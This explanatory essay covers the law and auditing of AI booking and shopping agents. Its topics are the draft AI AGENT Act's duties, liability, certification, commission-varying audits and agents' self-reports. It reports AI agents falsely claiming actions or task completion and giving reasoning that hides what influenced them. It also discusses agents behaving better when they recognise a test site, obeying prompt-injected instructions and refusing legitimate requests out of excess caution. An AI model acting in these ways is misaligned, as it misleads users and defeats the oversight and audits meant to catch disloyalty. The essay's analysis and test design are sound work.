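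Amazon wants agents to identify themselves in every case. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Among other things, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg such services should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. Perplexity has held that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

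Amazon's comparison fits some agents better than others. A delivery app presents a restaurant's menu under its own brand and comes between the restaurant and all of the app's customers, but the traveller's agent signs in to her own account, as a personal assistant would. The comparison also combines two separable demands. A site may need to know that a visitor is software, for example to limit how many pages it loads per minute, without having the right to turn it away. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, and Digital Watch reports that critics fear such rules will protect the platform from competition.

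If sites may exclude any agent that identifies itself, honest agents will lose customers to agents that conceal what they are. A duty to disclose is therefore much easier to defend if there is some limit on what sites may do with the information. An agent without such protection should still not lie. It can stop, tell the traveller that the site does not admit agents, and leave her to book the room herself or go elsewhere. This is less convenient for her, and if she relies on an agent because she cannot see the page, she may be unable to book the room.

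### Agents that follow the law

Each of these limits could apply even when the user tells the agent to ignore it. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and that designers should build them to refuse illegal actions. The paper focuses on high-stakes uses such as government and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but much of its reasoning also applies to smaller matters.

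The law depends partly on subordinates refusing to break it. A bookkeeper may refuse to falsify the accounts because he could go to prison. Software can't be imprisoned, so an employer who replaces the bookkeeper with an obedient agent removes that check. Courts can still punish the employer, but only if someone discovers the fraud, and they will rarely pursue a traveller who lied to save 60 euros. Building agents to refuse such requests restores the check without anyone having to discover the wrongdoing.

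*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent is breaking the law. In March a federal judge thought Comet's use of Amazon was probably illegal, and in August three appeals judges thought it probably wasn't. An agent told to avoid anything illegal would have had to predict how the courts would rule. An agent that treated every possible breach as forbidden would refuse much lawful work, and companies could make it refuse more by sending threatening letters.

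Breaking a contract is unlawful in a sense, but if a law-following agent had to obey every site's terms, any site could set rules for it. A hotel, for example, could stop it from comparing prices by adding a clause that forbids this. It makes more sense for the agent to refuse clear wrongs such as fraud, which the user never had the authority to permit, and to warn her about contested laws and contract terms. She can then decide whether to take a risk that falls mainly on her, and some wrongs will be left to the courts, as they are when people act for themselves.

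### What happens when every agent does it

Some conduct is harmless when one agent does it but damaging when millions do, as with the ten rooms. Suppose that holding ten rooms is worth 20 euros to a traveller, because she can wait for more information before choosing. Each late cancellation costs a hotel an average of 5 euros, since it resells most of the rooms. If every traveller holds ten rooms, each completed stay comes with nine cancellations, and hotels have to charge 45 euros more per stay to cover them, so each traveller pays an extra 45 euros for a benefit worth 20.

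A traveller cannot escape this by being the only one to hold a single room, because she would give up her 20 euros and still pay nearly all of the 45. An agent that considers only its own user will therefore hold ten rooms, and if every traveller has such an agent, each ends up 25 euros worse off. People could always have done this by hand, but most were discouraged by the tedium of making and cancelling ten bookings, which an agent can now do for them.

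Lying about rival offers also stops working once it is common. If the hotel in the earlier example matches a claimed 320-euro offer, it earns 10 euros over its minimum. If it insists on 380, it earns 70 over its minimum when the claim is false and loses the customer when it is true. With a share *f* of false claims, insisting earns 70*f* on average, so the hotel stops matching once *f* exceeds one in seven. A traveller with a genuine offer then can't use it to get a lower price, even if she would prefer this hotel at the same price.

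A large provider has some reason to limit how many rooms its agents book. Suppose its agents make a share *s* of all bookings. If it limits them to one room each, prices fall by 45*s* euros for everyone, but its own users lose flexibility worth 20 euros each, so they gain overall only when *s* is above four-ninths. A smaller provider that set this limit alone would leave its users worse off. Hotels could instead charge for holding a room or abolish free cancellation, but that would also penalise travellers whose plans really are uncertain.

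A shared rule would avoid this, which is the best argument for the kind of standard role Nottingham proposes. W3C could accept such a rule without giving hotels any claim on the agent, because every traveller would be better off if all agents followed it. But the rule would need careful limits. Providers could agree that no agent may hold more than two rooms for the same nights, which would protect a service that travellers use. An agreement that no agent may pay more than 400 euros, however, would be a buyers' cartel against the hotels, even if it benefited travellers for a while.

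## Duties in law and contract, and how to test for them

A shared rule for agents needs precise wording and someone with the power to enforce it. The most detailed attempt in the United States is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. It would let people use the agents they choose on the largest platforms and would give those agents legal duties to the people they act for.

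The bill's official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows a referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. An analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Warner's similar ACCESS Act of 2019 "went nowhere", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

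The bill seems to have changed little since the discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office released on 29 June. Both versions run to 25 pages and cite the same statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill lists the same duties as the draft, but does not mention the rule on passing authority to other agents. The clauses below follow the draft, so some words may differ in the bill.

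### The clauses of the AI AGENT Act

Under the draft, anyone who uses a *large online platform* may appoint one or more *custodial user agents* to deal with it "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. A large platform must offer registered agents an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it runs its own agent, it must give competitors an equivalent interface. It may charge for heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must tell the agent's provider why, report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and allow time to fix the problem. The provider can also appeal to the FTC.

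Under the bill, Amazon, which sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, could no longer exclude a registered agent simply because Amazon preferred its own. A small Lisbon hotel could still do so because it is far below the bill's threshold. The bill is also written for agents that use a separate access point to the platform. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

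In return for access, the agent owes its user the duties in this table. The second column applies them to the traveller who wants three nights in Lisbon for at most 450 euros.

| Duty in the draft | What it would mean for the booking |
|---|---|
| Safeguard the user's data | Protect her card details and emails |
| No benefit to the agent "to the detriment of the user" | Don't book a worse hotel for a commission |
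| No reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | Don't book a room she clearly cannot use |
| Nothing inconsistent with her "directions or reasonable expectations" | Find three consecutive nights and count the city tax |
| Use data only as the task requires, and never for advertising, profiling or sale | Don't tell hotels her limit or sell her travel dates |
| The care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | Read the cancellation terms |
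| Real-time records of its actions, available on request | Show her which sites it used and what it entered |
| No transfer of authority without her specific permission | Ask before handing the job to a specialist hotel agent |

Senator Mark Warner wrote in a letter to the Treasury, which his office (2026) publicised on 2 June, that agents should owe their principals a duty of loyalty like that of other fiduciaries. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) also calls for agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The draft's list of duties uses neither "loyalty" nor "fiduciary", and it requires less than either word suggests. A trustee who makes a secret profit from the trust generally has to hand it over even if the beneficiaries lost nothing. The draft forbids a benefit to the agent only if it leaves the user worse off. An agent that takes a commission to book a hotel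 worth 6 euros less to the traveller than another breaches the duty, but if the two hotels are worth the same to her, this clause lets the provider keep the commission. W3C's *Privacy Principles* are stricter, because they can treat a potential conflict of interest as disloyal.

The clause also names the wrong beneficiary. The draft defines the agent as software and the provider as whoever operates or offers it, but the clause forbids only conduct that will benefit the agent, which, as software, can't receive commissions. A court would probably read the clause to cover benefits to the provider, since otherwise the clause would have almost no effect, but might not extend it to benefits to the provider's sister company. Congress could fix this by naming the provider and its affiliates.

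The clause on reasonable expectations may cover some cases that this one does not, because few people expect their agent to take money for steering them. Under the draft's rule against waivers, no contract, terms of service or consent can limit the duties, and conflicting terms do not count in deciding what a user reasonably expects. A provider therefore could not escape the duties by mentioning "preferred partners" deep in its terms. But the rule would also stop a well-informed traveller from accepting slightly worse hotels in return for a free agent. Ordinary agency law, by contrast, lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest if she knows the facts. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the duties could push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

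The duties can conflict. When the man who wants to stop gambling asks his agent to place a bet, the agent has a duty to follow his direction, but losing the money is a reasonably foreseeable harm, and he cannot waive the rule against harm. A cautious provider would have its agent refuse the bet. The agent might also refuse to book non-refundable rooms, since these cost travellers money when plans change. The clause would work better if it let an agent proceed after warning the user about a risk that falls only on her.

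The standard of an ordinarily prudent person is strict for agents in some situations and lenient in others. No sensible person would forward a client's emails because of an instruction in a hotel review, so an agent that did this would fail the test, even though nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. W3C's duty of protection is less strict here, because it depends on what other user agents have shown to be feasible. The prudent-person standard is lenient when an agent overlooks a pre-ticked box for insurance, since people often miss the box too.

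The draft's definition of an agent creates a loophole. It defines a custodial user agent as software that the user has authorised to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Because these requirements are in the definition rather than among the agent's duties, an opaque agent with unlimited access to its user's accounts arguably isn't covered and would owe her nothing under the Act. It would have no right to use the platforms' interfaces, but it could still work through her browser. W3C's definition avoids this problem because it covers software that deals with outside websites for a user, however badly it does so.

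The rule on transferring authority plainly covers an agent that passes the booking to another company's hotel agent. But some providers rent a language model from another company to choose every click, and it is also unclear whether sending the task to that model counts as a transfer. If it does, each of these providers needs the user's express permission, and the model developer takes on all the duties in the table.

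### Who answers for a bad booking

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place fiduciary duties on the companies behind an agent, because an injured user cannot collect damages from software. The AI AGENT Act instead places the duties on the agent and requires its provider to take "reasonable measures" to make it comply. The Act treats a "pattern or practice" of violations by the agent as the provider's own.

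A traveller with one bad booking could therefore show that the agent broke its duty without showing that anyone is liable. The drafters may have wanted to avoid making providers liable for every mistake a language model makes. They could have done this more clearly by placing the duties on the provider and giving it a defence if it proves that it took reasonable care.

The draft AI AGENT Act would not let the traveller sue. She could complain to the FTC, which would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Another bill in the same package would let survivors sue when somebody uses their likeness in AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The AI AGENT Act would override state law only where the two are inconsistent, so the traveller might still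 have a claim in contract or negligence.

The draft is stronger against disloyalty that harms each user only slightly. The FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. A provider that took 6 euros' worth of comfort from each of a million travellers would have committed a million violations, and the FTC can seek more than 50,000 dollars for each knowing violation of its rules. No court would impose the full sum, but the provider could no longer assume that the fine would be smaller than the profit.

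Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not settle whether such a booking binds her, or how to divide the loss between her, the hotel, the platform and the provider when an agent misreads an instruction or obeys an injected one. The firm thinks existing rules on unauthorised payments and on undoing contracts fit such cases only partly. The bill would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes involving agents, but only harm to businesses and the government.

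European lawyers have paid more attention to whether the booking is binding. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model legislation, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. These generally attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, so the hotelier knows that he has a booking. In return, the consumer should have control over the assistant's settings, and its supplier should disclose conflicts of interest. The rules are only proposals, and the experiment with labelled sponsored books suggests that disclosure is a weaker remedy than the Act's ban on harmful self-dealing.

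Holding users to everything their agents do would be harsh when an agent does something bizarre. Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. A hotel should suspect an error if it receives a booking for forty rooms in one guest's name, but it has no reason to suspect one in an ordinary reservation at 520 euros, because a good agent will have kept the traveller's 450-euro limit secret. Keeping the limit secret therefore means the traveller loses some protection against her own agent's mistakes.

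Binding European Union law covers parts of the problem. Since 2022, companies have had to disclose when somebody has paid for a higher place in search results, although it is unclear whether a room that an agent has already booked counts as a search result. A directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defect in a commercial agent destroyed someone's private emails, they could claim compensation for the lost data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the traveller who got the worse hotel.

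### Registration and certification

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) hopes that independent agents will help people get past manipulative design, find better deals and check facts. She also warns that agents could let platforms control what people do, much as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. She thinks the preconditions for the better outcome are not yet in place. According to PYMNTS's summary of her analysis, a platform's own agent would also owe duties to its users, which matters because many people will use whatever agent the platform offers.

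The draft supports her caution about preconditions. It gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to find or write standards for revocable credentials, for verifying an agent's identity and for auditable records. The FTC would have the same time to establish how a platform can tell that a request comes from a user's agent. The Act would start to apply a year after it passed, even without the FTC's regulations, so if agencies miss these deadlines, the duties could take effect before there is a common way to check them.

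Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could let them vouch for themselves at first. The FTC or a certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. A certified provider would be presumed to comply with its duties unless an accuser proved otherwise (a *rebuttable presumption*). A certificate could therefore protect a disloyal provider if the certification body never tested for the influence of commissions. The draft requires these bodies to publish standards and assess providers periodically, but does not specify what they must test.

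The certifiers' independence is also limited. The FTC cannot recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but a body funded equally by three providers would satisfy this rule while depending on them for all its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis because bond issuers paid for their ratings. The FTC could avoid this conflict by assigning certifiers to providers at random and setting the fees itself.

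Registration might burden the agents that are easiest to trust. Kapoor and colleagues favour agents that run on the user's own machine because no company can then steer them. But the draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register before her agent could use a platform's interface, and a platform may refuse the agent if she has not. A hobbyist can fill in a form but can hardly afford certification. An exemption from everything except basic security checks would suit her better.

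### Loyalty by contract

Providers could also accept a duty of loyalty in their contracts with users, without waiting for Congress. In an April 2026 report for Loyal Agents, a Stanford project on agents that serve consumers, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of four providers and found that none accepts such a duty. Greenwood also drafted a model contract in which the provider does. A user could enforce such a contract herself, but she would not be able to enforce the AI AGENT Act herself.

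Whether her lawsuit would change the provider's behaviour depends on the remedy. Suppose the provider earns 10 euros for booking a hotel that is worth 6 euros less to her than the one it should have booked. Damages for breach of contract normally put the victim where she would have been if the contract had been kept, so she would receive 6 euros. Even if every traveller claimed and won, the provider would keep 4 euros per booking. If only a share *s* of them claimed and won, it would keep an average of 10 − 6*s* euros per booking.

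A contract could close this gap by making the provider hand over the commission as well, as a disloyal trustee would have to. The provider would still profit from breaches that nobody discovered. If users discovered one breach in a hundred, each discovery would have to cost the provider more than 1,000 euros to make disloyalty unprofitable. Courts in the United States usually refuse to enforce contract terms that punish instead of compensating, so a private contract could not easily impose that sum, but a regulator could impose it as a fine. A contractual duty of loyalty therefore works best as a supplement to public enforcement, or where users can easily detect a breach.

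A provider's willingness to sign the contract would also be some evidence of how it makes money. A provider funded by subscriptions loses little by promising to refuse commissions, while one funded by commissions would lose its income. If a model contract became well known, a careful buyer could learn something from a provider's refusal to sign it. Few travellers read terms of service, but consumer organisations and employers that buy agents for their staff do.

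American contract law already gives people some protection against mistakes in automated transactions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 10(2), a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot remove this right by agreement. Greenwood's report applies section 10(2) to AI agents.

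Suppose the traveller types "June" into a booking platform's chat assistant when she means July, and it books at once without showing her the dates. She can undo the booking under section 10(2). If the assistant had shown her the dates and asked her to confirm them, she would probably need a remedy other than section 10(2). The section therefore gives platforms a reason to include one clear confirmation step.

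The section helps the traveller less when her own agent makes the mistake on a hotel's website. It covers errors "made by the individual", and a court would have to decide whether her software's misreading counts as hers. If the hotel's site displayed a summary before payment, the agent had an opportunity to correct the dates, even though the traveller never saw them. The section does not cover disloyalty, because an agent that picks a hotel for its commission has not made an error.

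### Forty consumer cases

A legal duty of loyalty has little effect unless somebody can find out when an agent breaks it. The Loyal Agents project made an early attempt to test for such breaches by running 47 scenarios on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model passed 33 of the 40 scenarios that concerned consumers. It failed some scenarios by refusing requests that a loyal agent should have carried out.

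The legal duties make it more important to count such refusals as failures, because a provider that is penalized for foreseeable harm but not for excessive caution has a reason to build an agent that refuses too much.

The overall score is weak evidence of loyalty, however, because only two of the 40 consumer cases tested a conflict of interest. An agent that betrayed its user in half of such conflicts would still pass both cases a quarter of the time. The other cases may show whether an agent is careful or obedient, but an agent can be both and still favour hotels that pay its provider. The model tested is also much weaker than the agents people use now, so its results could mislead in either direction. A newer model might refuse less often, but it might also be better at following a provider's instruction to favour partners.

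The project's scenarios are still useful as a first draft of a test suite, because it is easier for lawyers and engineers to argue about whether a particular response was loyal than about what "loyal" means in general. But a pass mark of 33 out of 40 would be a poor basis for a certificate, let alone for a legal presumption that the provider complies.

### An audit that varies the commission

A stronger audit would apply the test of loyalty directly, by changing the commission and nothing else. It could work as follows:

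1. The auditor builds a copy of a booking site on which two hotels suit a given traveller equally well.
2. For each run, a random draw decides which of the two pays the provider. The names, photographs and positions of the hotels are also shuffled.
3. The agent receives the commission through the same channel as in the real product, whether that is its standing instructions, a database or a separate ranking program.
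4. The auditor runs the complete task from the first question to the final report, and does so many times, because a model can respond differently to the same request.
5. The auditor compares how often the agent books a hotel when it pays and when its rival pays.

If the commission has no influence, the two rates should differ only by chance. Shuffling the names matters because a model may choose a particular chain more often for reasons unrelated to the commission. A separate comparison of the names would show this.

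An auditor needs more runs to detect a smaller effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between two rates near one-half, at the usual significance level, the auditor needs roughly 4/δ² runs in each group. That is about 100 runs per group for a difference of 20 percentage points and about 1,600 for a difference of 5 points. The 5-point difference is worth detecting because it can affect many bookings. If the paying hotel gets 52.5 percent of the bookings and its equally good rival gets 47.5 percent, the commission has shifted 2.5 percent of them. Across a million closely matched bookings, that is 25,000 extra bookings for the paying hotels and, at 10 euros each, 250,000 euros for the provider.

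Testing with equally good hotels reveals any influence a commission has on the agent's choice, but the AI AGENT Act forbids only influence that leaves the user worse off. The auditor therefore also needs pairs in which the paying hotel is worse by a known amount. The auditor could state the traveller's priorities in the request, such as a price and a maximum distance, to make it clear which hotel is better. Varying the size of the commission would also show whether the agent weighs the user's money against the provider's or simply favours any hotel labelled a partner.

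The test should cover more than the final choice, because a commission can also influence which questions the agent asks and which listings it opens first. The auditor can compare these, and the wording of the summaries, in the same runs.

Such an audit needs access to the provider's real product. A company could submit a specially prepared version for testing, or the agent could recognise an artificial website and behave better there. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. An auditor can make this harder by using ordinary accounts, realistic pages and requests that real users have agreed to share.

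A hotel that pays a commission could test whether it affects live bookings by switching it on and off on randomly chosen days and comparing how many bookings the agents send. The hotel has its own reason to find out, since a provider that promises unbiased advice should not be selling influence, and one that does sell influence may be overcharging for it. The test would work only if the provider learns of each change quickly, and other hotels' prices would add noise. But it requires no access to the model, and the provider could not easily tell test days from ordinary ones.

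Neither test can detect bias from the model's training or from the provider's ownership of a hotel, since there is no payment to switch off. Here the auditor would have to compare the agent's choices with those of independent agents or informed people. That evidence is weaker, because people with no conflict of interest also disagree about hotels.

### The agent's account of its own actions

Most users will never see an audit and will judge an agent by what it tells them, which can be false. In April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 frequently claimed to have taken actions that it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop. When testers challenged it, the model often defended the claim by making up more details. A hotel-booking agent with this fault might say it had compared twenty hotels when it had opened only two.

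OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had flagged 2.1 percent of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, down from 4.8 percent for o3, in a sample of conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic. These are the company's own measurements, they cover chat in general, and newer models have since replaced both models. Even the lower rate would be high for reports about money. An agent that made 50 bookings a year and misreported 2.1 percent of them would mislead its user about once a year.

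Agents with more freedom also gave false reports. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and control of a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The study was exploratory, and some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so it does not show how often agents give false reports. It does show why a user should not treat an agent's report of a hotel booking as proof. A confirmation number that she can check with the hotel is much better evidence.

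An agent's explanation of its choice is even less dependable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. A commission could influence an agent in the same way. If it tipped the choice towards hotel B, the agent might explain with apparent sincerity that B has the better location, so its written reasoning would not clear the provider of disloyalty.

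The records that the AI AGENT Act requires should therefore come from the ordinary program that carries out the agent's actions, not from the language model. That program can directly record which pages it loaded, what it typed into each form and how much it paid. The draft doesn't specify who or what writes the record, so a provider might try to comply with a summary that the model writes afterwards. A technical standard could rule this out and require a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

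Accurate records of actions would still leave out much of what the traveller needs. They would show that the agent opened hotel B, but not necessarily which hotels appeared in the results, what commission each one paid, or what preferences the provider had set in its standing instructions. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, the models usually omitted the sponsorship without giving false information about the flights. A duty to keep records of payments and rejected options would give an auditor evidence to examine. Few users would want to read these records, but they could give them to a consumer organisation, which could look for patterns across thousands of bookings.

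Such records also raise a privacy problem, because a complete log of an agent's actions can reveal much of its user's private life. The draft lets users order the deletion of records, which protects their privacy but may destroy evidence of a breach. It would be reasonable to keep the detailed log on the user's own device, under her control, and have the provider retain only what it was paid and for which booking. The provider's records would then contain little about her private life but would still include the payments it has a reason to hide.
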